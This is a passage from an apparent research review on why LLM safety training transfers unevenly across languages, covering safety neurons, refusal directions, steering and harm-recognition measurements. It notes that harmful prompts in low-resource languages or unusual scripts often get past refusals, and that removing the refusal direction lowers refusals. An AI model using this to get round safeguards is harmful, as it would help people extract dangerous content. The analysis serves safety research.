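Here *h* is the hidden state entering the layer, *k*ⱼ is the pattern that neuron *j* responds to, and *v*ⱼ is the vector it adds when it responds. Using a set of English prompts and a classifier trained on English comments, they found that 36 of the 196,608 neurons both added toxic content and were active while the model continued toxic prompts. Some of these neurons promote words with related meanings in many languages at once, such as words for sex in English, Spanish and Russian.

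Turning down the 36 neurons lowered the average toxicity score across all 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is more than a correlation, because changing components found with English prompts changed behavior in the other languages. English DPO seems to work in much the same way, since it made these neurons less active in every language.

The formula also suggests why alignment would affect how much transfers. Suppose *k* · *h* is 4 for a toxic prompt in English, 3.5 in Spanish and 1 in Hindi. Switching off the neuron then removes a large toxic contribution in English and Spanish but a small one in Hindi, where other neurons must supply most of the toxicity. The search started from English material, so it would have missed any neurons that add toxic content only in Hindi.

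Avoiding toxic words probably transfers more easily than refusing, because a model can avoid them by suppressing the neurons that promote certain words. To refuse, it has to recognize a harmful request, which may contain no offensive words, and then write a suitable answer. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that refusals transfer poorly, even to Chinese.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* provides similar evidence for refusals. It defines a language's safety neurons as those whose activity differs clearly between harmful and harmless prompts in that language. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models answer fewer harmful prompts in several other languages, but the size of the effect varied a good deal. To explain the variation, the paper compares the sets of safety neurons for eight languages, using the Jaccard similarity:

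similarity = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

If two languages each have 100 safety neurons and share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or 33%. High-resource languages overlapped more with one another than low-resource languages did with them or with each other. The paper concludes that amplifying English safety neurons helps little in a language with different ones.

That explanation is plausible, but low overlap can have other causes. If a model barely separates harmful from harmless prompts in Bengali, or if the Bengali translations are poor, the search will pick neurons partly by chance, and a partly random set overlaps little with any other set. This would also explain why low-resource languages overlap so little with each other. The similarity also depends on the sizes of the sets. If English had 100 safety neurons and Bengali had the same 100 plus 300 more, the similarity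 would be only 25%, even though the Bengali set would contain all the English neurons.

### Exam scores and the recognition of harm

Yang and colleagues approached the question from another side. Instead of comparing many languages in one model, they compared models of different sizes in one language, Swahili. For each model, they trained LASA's classifier, again without Swahili examples, and measured how accurately it told harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones. They then related this accuracy to the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

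harm recognition = *c* × [1 − *a* × e^(−*b* × exam accuracy)]

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the curve to the results. With invented values of 3 for *a*, 8 for *b* and 0.95 for *c*, exam scores of 25%, 35%, 45% and 55% would correspond to harm recognition of 56%, 78%, 87% and 92%. Raising the exam score from 25% to 35% adds about 21 points of harm recognition, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds about 4. A model therefore needs only modest competence in Swahili before a classifier trained on other languages works in Swahili.

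For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve accounts for 98.8% of the variation in harm recognition (*R*² = 0.988). Yang and colleagues list six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the curve probably has six points and three adjustable constants. The fit supports a steady rise with diminishing gains, but it can't show that this particular formula is right, because almost any flexible curve will lie close to six points that rise and then level off. For Thai and for the Qwen3 models, the average *R*² is about 0.90. The paper lists only three Qwen3 models, and a curve with three constants can often pass exactly through three points.

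One advantage of this comparison over Li and colleagues' test is that Swahili's script, tokenization and share of the pretraining text stay roughly the same as the models get larger, because models in one family normally share a tokenizer and much of their pretraining data. None of these factors can therefore explain why the larger models recognize more harm. Something else that grows with size must explain it, probably a better understanding of Swahili. The exam score measures that understanding, not how closely the Swahili and English hidden states match, so the curve supports the pretraining explanation only indirectly.

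Models that recognize more harm in Swahili don't necessarily gain more from English safety training. Larger Qwen2.5 models seem to recognize more harm in Swahili, yet in Bu and colleagues' experiment, English DPO improved Swahili answers far less in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion one. The recognition and DPO results come from studies with different prompts and measures, which may explain part of the conflict. Even so, a measure that predicts recognition well may predict refusals poorly.

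### Whether script matters

A language that uses the Latin alphabet shares tokens with English, including names and many word roots. These shared tokens could make the model's representations of that language more similar to those of English during pretraining, even if the model sees little text in the language.

Longpre and colleagues measured how much one language helps or hurts another when a model learns both. They first recorded how well a model trained on the target language alone predicted text after 42 billion tokens. They then trained a model on an equal mix of two languages and counted the tokens it needed to predict the target language equally well:

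transfer score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs / 42 billion)

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. These scores correspond to about 94 billion and 100 billion tokens, respectively, though the conversion is approximate because the published scores are normalized. Both averages are negative, so a shared script reduces interference but does not produce a net benefit on average.

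Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script and belonging to the same language family both helped, but sharing a script helped more. They take this as a sign that transfer between languages comes mainly from shared word pieces. Their study covers 1,444 language pairs, but they measured only 80 directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

Some of their other results fit poorly with that view. Hebrew, whose script hardly any other language uses, was among the five most helpful partners for 11 of 30 languages. Transfer is also often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely correlated with how much B helped A (−0.11). A shared script is mutual, so it can't explain why one language helps another but isn't helped in return. These scores also measure prediction of raw text, which von Rad and colleagues found to be separate from how well representations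 align.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to Latin letters, which changed the script but not the language. They then compared which neurons in Llama and Gemma models responded to each version. They looked only at language-associated neurons, meaning those with low entropy, a measure of how evenly a neuron's activity is spread across languages. A neuron that is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.53, while a neuron that is equally active in all four has the maximum, 1.39.

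The romanized sentences activated largely different language-associated neurons from the same sentences in their original script, with a Jaccard similarity typically below 0.3. They shared almost none of these neurons with English. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi changed most of the neurons. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed far fewer neurons, and the similarity often stayed above 0.7 in languages with distinctive scripts. The pattern held in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanized text fairly well.

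Writing Hindi in Latin letters therefore doesn't move these neurons toward the English ones. This doesn't show that models organize all their hidden states by script, because the selection leaves out neurons that respond to the same meaning in every language. Those neurons have high entropy, and they are the ones that would carry safety training from English to Hindi. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons specific to Hindi in its native script to their average values for English, a small Llama model switched from Hindi to fluent English. The selected neurons seem to determine which language the model writes, which matters for wording a refusal but not necessarily for recognizing harm.

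In Karthikeyan and colleagues' Fake-English experiment, encoders transferred almost as well when the two languages shared no tokens, which suggests that script itself is a weak barrier. Familiarity may explain the difference from Verma and colleagues' results on romanized text. The encoders were trained on the whole English Wikipedia in the altered characters, whereas a language model's training data probably include little Hindi in the exact spelling that a conversion tool produces. Verma and colleagues reject a lack of data as the explanation because the larger models understand the romanized text, but a model can understand a rare spelling and still process it differently from a common one.

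They also suggest, but didn't test, that prompts in unusual scripts might get past a model's safeguards because the network processes them differently. A test could compare how often a model refuses the same harmful Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters, with harmless prompts in both scripts as a control. The two versions would still differ in more than script, because the tokenizer splits them differently and the training data contains different amounts of each.

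### Languages that separate script from data

The safety results in held-out languages don't follow script. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and gained little from plain fine-tuning, while Thai has its own script and gained a lot. The averages across Yang and colleagues' held-out languages show no clear advantage for the Latin alphabet either. In Llama, fine-tuning removed an average of 65% of the failures in the Latin-script languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Javanese and Swahili) and 72% in the others (Thai, Arabic and Bengali). In Qwen, the figures were 60% and 83%. Without Swahili, the Latin-script average rises to 79% in Llama, above the average for the other group, and to 74% in Qwen, still below it.

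In all three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, the refusal rate was higher in Swahili than in Amharic, which is also a low-resource language but has its own script. In Llama, the Swahili rate was about four times as high. But script may explain little of this difference. When Zhou and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of text in each language, Amharic still matched English less well than Swahili did. Those models shared no vocabulary, so Swahili couldn't have benefited from sharing letters with English.

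Comparing the same language across models is more informative because the script stays the same. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* reports the number of unsafe answers models gave to 313 harmful prompts before their weights were edited.

| Unsafe answers out of 313 | English | Vietnamese | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 31 | 61 | 149 | 109 | 179 |
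| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 10 | 9 | 79 | 39 | 110 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 42 | 30 | 56 | 118 | 182 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 | 64 | 64 | 81 | 100 | 157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 21 | 12 | 39 | 48 | 98 |

Llama-3.2-3B gave 13 times as many unsafe answers in Japanese as in English, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gave slightly fewer in Japanese. The language is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the models. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, may have been trained on more Japanese text, either in pretraining or in safety training. It may also have learned something useful for Japanese from Chinese, since the two languages share many characters. If so, a script's effect on transfer depends on whether the model was trained on a lot of text in it, not on whether it is the Latin alphabet.

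The Qwen models were also much less safe in English than the Llama models of similar size, so their smaller gap between languages doesn't show that safety training transferred better or that Japanese users were safer. The three-billion-parameter models gave almost the same number of unsafe answers in Japanese, 79 and 81.

In all five models, Bengali had the most unsafe answers and Hebrew had more than English. Neither shares a script with any other language in the table, and both have less text online than the rest. We would expect these results whether transfer depended on script or on the amount of data, so these two languages can't show which matters.

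### Tokenizer fertility

Another possible predictor is tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens into which a model splits a word:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

English words are often a single token, so English fertility (the average number of tokens per word) is only slightly above 1. Fertility can be several times higher in a language that the tokenizer handles badly. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a sample of text. A language that makes up little of the sample gets few merges, so its words stay in small pieces.

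Script affects fertility too. Computers usually store a basic Latin letter as one byte, a Cyrillic or Hebrew letter as two, and a Thai, Bengali or Amharic character as three. Many tokenizers fall back on single bytes when they have no entry for a character. The Swahili greeting *habari* has six letters, so it becomes at most six tokens. The Amharic greeting *selam* is written with three characters that take up nine bytes, so it could become nine tokens.

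High fertility, where the tokenizer splits words into many tokens, could weaken transfer in three ways. A byte or a two-letter fragment occurs in thousands of unrelated words, so its own vector carries almost no information about meaning. The model also uses its first layers to recombine the pieces, which leaves fewer layers for matching the word to English. Finally, the prompt becomes longer, so its last token has to gather information from more places.

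Von Rad and colleagues' experiment with English and German suggests that a poor tokenizer by itself may only delay alignment. The delay could matter more in a language the model barely knows.

Fertility is hard to compare across languages because a word isn't the same unit in each of them. The Swahili word *ninakupenda* means "I love you". If a tokenizer splits it into four tokens, its fertility is 4, while the English sentence, with three tokens for three words, has a fertility of 1. The Swahili fertility is four times as high, but the Swahili version is only a third longer in tokens. Thai doesn't put spaces between words, so its fertility also depends on how the text is divided into words. Comparing the number of tokens in translations of the same sentences avoids both problems.

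### Why the predictors are hard to separate

Script, fertility and the amount of text tend to go together. Most languages with a lot of text online use the Latin alphabet, and tokenizers usually split their words into fewer tokens. A simple comparison can therefore show a large effect for one of these factors even if it has none. In the following invented example, English safety training removes 80% of the failures in every language with plenty of text and 20% in every language with little, whatever the script.

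| | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of text | 5 languages, 80% removed | 1 language, 80% removed |
| Little text | 1 language, 20% removed | 3 languages, 20% removed |
| Average over all languages | 70% removed | 35% removed |

In this example, the Latin alphabet appears to double the benefit, although the example was built so that script has no effect. Comparing languages within each row shows that it has none, but this comparison is possible only because one language with plenty of text uses another script and one with little text uses the Latin alphabet. In real studies with 7 to 17 languages, conclusions about script depend heavily on a few such languages, including Thai, Czech and Swahili.

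Translation quality adds to the problem. Researchers often create test prompts by machine translation, which tends to be worse in languages with little text. A bad translation can make a harmful request confusing or harmless, so the model's answer is weak evidence about its safety. Yang and colleagues found that Llama failed on 39% of Bengali prompts in MultiJail, which native speakers translated, and on 65% in a translated version of HarmBench. Its English failure rates were similar, at 13% and 11%. Translation may explain some of the difference in Bengali, but the tests also contain different requests.

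Judging the answers has the same weakness. If judges make more mistakes in languages with little text, those mistakes can look like a difference in transfer. One remedy is to translate the answers into English first, but when Yang and colleagues tested this, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging Swahili answers fell from 80% to 75%, a difference of about one answer.

Statistical adjustment can't fully solve this, because some of the predictors probably cause others. On the pretraining explanation, more Swahili text leads to better alignment with English, which leads to more transfer. A regression that includes both alignment and the amount of text might then find no effect for text, even though text increases transfer by improving alignment. The same regression would also be misleading if more text separately improved alignment and the model's ability to write a coherent refusal, because alignment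 would then predict transfer without causing it.

Separating these possibilities requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. Leino and Tiedemann, Zhou and colleagues, and von Rad and colleagues did this for translations, the amount of text and the tokenizer, but they measured alignment or text prediction rather than refusals. Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured behavior after safety training, but they used existing pretrained models.

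Researchers could combine the two in one experiment by pretraining several copies of a model with the same tokenizer and the same English text, but with Swahili making up, say, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the total. They would give each copy the same safety training in English. They would compare the harmfulness directions in English and Swahili before that training, and count refusals of harmful and harmless Swahili prompts after it. In further copies, they could replace every Swahili character with an unfamiliar one, as Karthikeyan and colleagues did with English, to test the effect of script without changing the language.

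If the necessity claim is right, refusals of harmful prompts should rise with the overlap between the two harmfulness directions, and the altered script should matter only as far as it reduces that overlap. If refusals rose with the amount of Swahili text while the overlap stayed the same, pretraining would matter for some other reason, perhaps because the model had learned to write better Swahili.

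## Whether models miss the harm or fail to act on it

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Both failures count equally toward the attack success rate, but they need different remedies. The first requires improving the model's comprehension of Swahili, while the second may require only a small adjustment so that the refusals it learned in English also work in Swahili.

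### Harmful prompts with low scores

Aziz and colleagues argue that the models they tested mostly recognize the harm but don't act on it. They computed a single harmfulness direction, *r*, from prompts in all ten of their high-resource languages. They then scored prompts in every language by how far the hidden state *h* lies along it:

score = (*h* · *r*) / length of *r*

They read the hidden states at the layer where this direction had the most influence on refusals, which was layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. To measure how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, they used AUROC:

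AUROC = share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the harmful one scores higher

AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and far above 0.5 even in the weakest combination of model and language. But harmful prompts had lower scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

A language can have a high AUROC and a low refusal rate because AUROC depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, while the model refuses only when a score passes a threshold. In this invented example, harmless prompts score 0 on average in every language, harmful English prompts average 10, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. Scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns show the results if the threshold moves to halfway between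 each language's two averages.

| Average score of harmful prompts | AUROC | Harmful prompts refused, threshold 5 | Harmful prompts refused, halfway threshold | Harmless prompts refused, halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (English) | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 16% | 98% | 2% |
| 2.7 | 0.97 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

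When harmful prompts have an average score of 2.7, they score higher than harmless ones 97% of the time, yet the model refuses only 1% of them. Lowering the refusal threshold fixes most of these failures. When the average is 1, lowering the threshold mainly replaces missed refusals with wrong ones, because the model then refuses nearly a third of harmless prompts.

Aziz and colleagues also found that removing the direction made the models refuse less often, and that adding it to the hidden states made Qwen refuse more harmful prompts in every resource tier. Lower-resource tiers needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rate, as we would expect if their prompts start further below the threshold.

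### Recalibrating the decision

If the harm signal in a language is present but too weak, a few examples in that language should be enough to find the right threshold. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a small classifier that controls the model's hidden states without changing its weights.

They first computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and described every prompt by its position along ten axes derived from them. They trained a logistic regression on these ten numbers, using prompts in the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and chose the threshold that best separated the two kinds. When the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, the system adds the pooled harmfulness direction to the hidden state, multiplied by

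λ = upper quartile of harmful scores − lower quartile of harmless scores

where both quartiles come from the high-resource languages. When it doesn't flag the prompt, the system takes the direction out, which makes an unnecessary refusal less likely.

They judged the result by refusal selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. They compared their method with two existing steering methods, which they adapted to the same data. CAST steers the model when a prompt's hidden state is similar enough to a stored pattern, and AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt.

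| Refusal selectivity, average of six low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Classifier, plus 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

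Neither adapted method beat the unmodified models on average, so the gain from 34.0 to 54.5 is more informative than the lead over the adapted methods. AdaSteer did badly because it refused 52.8% of harmless prompts.

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any examples in the target language, so these models must represent something about harmful prompts similarly across languages. In Llama, the same classifier made results worse until it had the 32 examples per class. Aziz and colleagues see this as a calibration problem, which fits the invented example, where a threshold that works for English can be useless in other languages.

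The steering also gives a rough way to divide the remaining failures between missed harm and a failure to act.

| Harmful prompts in six low-resource languages, % | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 59.2 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| Flagged but not refused | 25.3 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Not flagged but refused | 3.4 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Not flagged and not refused | 12.0 | 8.6 | 25.9 |

In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures are prompts that the classifier missed. In Qwen, the classifier flagged about two thirds of the remaining failures, but the model still didn't refuse them after the addition. This was most extreme in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts and Qwen didn't refuse more than half of those (52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts).

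The evidence that Qwen fails to act on harm it recognizes is weaker than it looks, because the judge was told to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly refuse. Some of Qwen's Amharic failures may therefore be nonsense, and changing a harm signal would not teach the model to write Amharic. The check on general ability doesn't help here. Exam accuracy barely changed after steering, but Qwen scored only 26.2% in Amharic beforehand, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to fall.

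### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The harmless prompts in this test come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones come from collections of blatantly harmful requests. The two sets differ in subject, vocabulary and style as well as in harm. A model that recognizes a few Amharic words for weapons and crimes could therefore separate them without understanding the requests.

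Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this objection. They trained a logistic regression on English hidden states to separate 200 harmful prompts from 250 harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to translations in nine languages. They ran an easy and a hard version of the test. The easy version paired harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. The hard version used XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded like harmful requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy version and 0.534 on the hard one, so the hard version removes at least that shortcut.

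The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. It also gives chrF for the hard prompts, which were translated into each language and back into English. chrF scores from 0 to 100 how closely the letter sequences in the result match those in the English originals. The last column shows the share of harmful prompts that the same Qwen model refused in the test by Aziz and colleagues.

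| | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, hard | chrF | Harmful prompts refused by Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 100 | 89.5 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 72.8 | 85.1 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 67.6 | not tested |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 62.4 | 81.3 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 67.7 | 82.5 |
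| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 72.0 | 66.3 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 68.6 | not tested |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 61.9 | 22.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 55.5 | 4.4 |

On the easy prompts, Balani and Panda reproduced the earlier result. Going from easy to hard prompts lowered Qwen's AUROC by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. For Amharic, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so Qwen may do no better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

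Changing the threshold can't fix this. If the scores follow the same bell curves as in the invented example, an AUROC of 0.786 means that the best threshold for Swahili would catch about 71% of harmful prompts and flag about 29% of harmless ones. In Amharic, the figures would be 54% and 46%. Aziz and colleagues' selectivity of 54.5 doesn't conflict with this, because they measured it with easy harmless prompts. When they tested their classifier on prompts from MultiJail and from IndoSafety, a set written and edited by native speakers of Indonesian languages, they replaced only the harmful prompts. It is unknown how often their steered models refuse a Swahili question about something like storing pesticides safely.

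Poor translation could also explain the losses. As evidence against this, Balani and Panda point to Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, which have similar chrF scores of about 68 but lost 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively. After they adjusted for chrF, resource tier still correlated with the loss at about 0.70 in both models. However, chrF can miss the errors that matter most here. "How do I kill the lights?" is harmless because "kill" means "turn off", but a translation that uses the literal word for killing could still yield nearly the same English sentence when translated back.

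Tokenizer fertility is harder to rule out. Also adjusting for it reduced the correlation with resource tier to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Hindi is evidence against fertility being the whole explanation, because Qwen splits Hindi words into about as many tokens as Amharic words, yet Hindi lost only 0.069. The data cover nine languages, only three of them low-resource, which is too few to separate these factors.

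The comparison also changes the harmful prompts and the layer, not just the harmless prompts. For each version, Balani and Panda used the layer where the classifier worked best in English. In Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. Yang and colleagues had located this model's semantic bottleneck at layer 19, after which hidden states increasingly group by language again. Some of the loss could therefore come from using a layer where the hidden states for Amharic and English have already moved apart. This is less likely in Aya, where the classifier worked best on the hard prompts at layer 20 of 32, a depth at which hidden states in other models still group mainly by meaning.

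More basically, it is unclear which XSTest prompts count as harmful. Balani and Panda describe the 200 prompts they call harmful as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, and the other 250 as the remaining safe prompts. If so, neither group would be harmful and the test would measure something else. The description is probably wrong, because the rest of the paper treats the 200 prompts as harmful, but readers can't confirm this from the text.

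They also cite a 2026 study by Schwarz, in which AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and wording. Schwarz did not compare languages, and used a difference between averages, as Aziz and colleagues do to compute their direction. Balani and Panda instead used logistic regression, which reached 0.997 on the hard English prompts. The simpler method may therefore fail on matched prompts even in languages the model handles well.

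### Recognition in a language and recognition shared with English

A classifier trained on English can fail in Swahili even if the model separates harmful from harmless Swahili prompts, because the model may separate them along a different direction. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided this problem by training a separate classifier for each language. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of the same structure and length, made by replacing the harmful phrase. They then translated the pairs into 17 languages and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

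AUROC stayed at or above 0.85 in the top three resource tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili. It was lower in the fourth tier, and in Yoruba and Zulu it was close to chance in the late layers of all three models. Models therefore seem to fail to recognize harm only in the least-resourced languages. Even in those languages, the information may be present in earlier layers and lost in later ones.

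Swahili illustrates the difference between the two kinds of test. A classifier trained on Swahili reaches at least 0.85 on these matched prompts, while Balani and Panda's classifier trained on English reaches about 0.79 in Qwen on theirs. The numbers aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differ, but the gap is what we would expect if the models represent harm in Swahili somewhat differently than in English. The classifier trained on Swahili may also be learning individual words. If the harmful prompts often contain the Swahili word for "bomb" and the matched harmless ones contain the word for "cake", the classifier can separate them by those words alone, without any concept of harm.

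Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the features used by the English classifiers and those used by the classifiers for other languages, where 0° means the same features and 90° means nothing in common. The angle was 40° to 65° for high-resource languages, depending on the model, and 85° to 90° for the lowest tier. Part of the angle is probably noise, since two classifiers trained on different halves of the same English data would also differ somewhat. The steady increase from tier to tier is therefore more informative than the size of any one angle.

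Ifebi and colleagues then sorted failures by whether the harm signal was weak, the refusal signal was weak, or both. In most failures, both were weak. A few in the lowest tier had only a weak harm signal, and none had only a weak refusal signal. This conflicts with the claim that models fail in low-resource languages mainly because they recognize harm but don't act on it, although the result depends on where Ifebi and colleagues set the line between weak and strong. They describe the usual problem as a harm signal that is present but too small to trigger a refusal, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues found.

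*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) gives more weight to failures of recognition. It reports that harmful prompts lie much closer to harmless ones in the models' representations in low-resource languages than in English, and that this shortfall in distance correlates strongly with the attack success rate. Training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to remove the shortfall brought attack success rates in low-resource languages to near zero. But the correlation fits either explanation. In the invented example, a lower average score for harmful prompts reduces both their distance from harmless ones and the refusal rate, even though AUROC stays close to 1.

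Oppong and colleagues make the most pessimistic case. They used questions that a model should decline, machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers, to measure how much of the English harmfulness direction reappears in four African languages. The table gives this retained component at layer 16.

| Retained component, % | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3 | −7.4 | −1.1 |
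| Twi | 5.8 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Amharic | −7.4 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The figure for Swahili in Llama is consistent with a high AUROC. It matches the 2.7 row in the invented example, where the model refuses hardly any harmful prompts even though they almost always rank above harmless ones. The values near or below zero can't be explained this way, because they imply an AUROC of about 0.5 or less along the English direction. The difference from Aziz and colleagues' results may come from the prompts, the layer, or the use of English alone instead of ten languages. The tokenizers also break Amharic into so many pieces that this probably distorts the measurement itself, as Oppong and colleagues warn.

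They conclude that the models understand the concepts but that this understanding doesn't trigger a refusal. They cite an example in which Mistral complies with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili. This shows that Mistral understood the request, but a model can understand what someone wants without representing it as harmful. Their other evidence is correlational, and they call for experiments that change the hidden states directly.

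### Adding the English refusal direction

Two studies did change the hidden states. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the harmfulness direction in each of 14 languages. They call it the refusal direction, because they kept only harmful prompts that the model leaned toward refusing and chose the layer and token with the most influence on refusals. The directions were nearly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction made models less likely to refuse in every language, so refusals in different languages seem to rely on a common mechanism.

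But in most languages, harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated than in English. The harmful prompts that the models answered fell between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones they refused. When Wang and colleagues shifted the answered prompts toward the refused ones, the models refused nearly all of them. This supports the idea that the signal in those prompts was present but too weak.

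The silhouette score, which here measures how well hidden states group into harmful and harmless, is not a reliable guide to refusal when comparing individual languages. In Llama, the score was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen, though not in Gemma. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba hidden states form compact groups that are still poorly separated.

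Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English refusal direction to the hidden states and counting how often the model complied with harmful prompts.

| | Silhouette score, harmful and harmless | Compliance before (%) | Compliance after adding the English direction (%) |
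|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24 | 1 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92 | 43 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88 | 41 |

English had a silhouette score of 0.356 and a compliance rate of 4.9%. Wang and colleagues found a similar partial effect for Yoruba in Gemma, where adding the English direction lowered compliance from 58% to 28%. In most other languages, compliance fell to zero.

Ivanova reads the Tajik and Bashkir results as a limit on how far the English direction can produce refusals in poorly represented languages. They could also mean that the addition was too small. If the signal must reach 5 for the model to refuse, and the addition raises it by 4, a Belarusian prompt that starts at 4 ends at 8, well above the threshold, while a Tajik prompt that starts at 0 ends at 4, just below it. Compliance fell by 49 points in Tajik and 23 in Belarusian, so the later layers clearly respond to the signal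 in Tajik. Testing several larger additions would show whether compliance keeps falling.

Adding the direction shows that the model can often produce a refusal in Tajik once the signal is strong enough, but it doesn't test whether the model recognizes harm. It pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt, whether or not the model detected any harm, and Ivanova's compliance rates cover only harmful prompts.

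Her measurements also suggest that single-layer studies disagree because a language can look unrelated to English at one layer and be partly aligned with it at another. At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly at right angles to it. Bashkir was most like English around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik around layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues' table covers only layer 16, so it may miss some overlap.

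Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful prompts in Persian in Aziz and colleagues' test, whereas the larger Qwen model complied with 92% in Tajik. A model's ability in a close relative evidently doesn't help much when the script differs, though Tajik also has far less text online. Ivanova's results come from a single model and from machine translations that she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. She is least confident about Bashkir.

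### A matter of degree

Most of these findings are consistent if recognition comes in degrees and depends on the prompt as well as the language. In Qwen, Swahili would be near the middle of the invented table for blatantly harmful requests and near the bottom for requests that closely resemble harmless ones. Both of the following results could then hold for the same model, since Aziz and colleagues tested blatant requests and found a signal that needed recalibrating, while Balani and Panda tested subtle ones and found too little signal to recalibrate.

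The two studies also support each other. For the eight languages that both tested in Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC on the hard prompts ranks the languages in almost the same order as refusal rates do. The easy prompts predict refusal much less well. Hindi reaches an AUROC of 1.000 on them, but Qwen refuses only 66.3% of harmful Hindi prompts. How well a model separates similar prompts may therefore be a good measure of how strongly it represents harm, even though the refusal test used blatant requests. But eight languages is a small sample, and hard-prompt AUROC and refusal rates both also rise with the amount of text available in a language.

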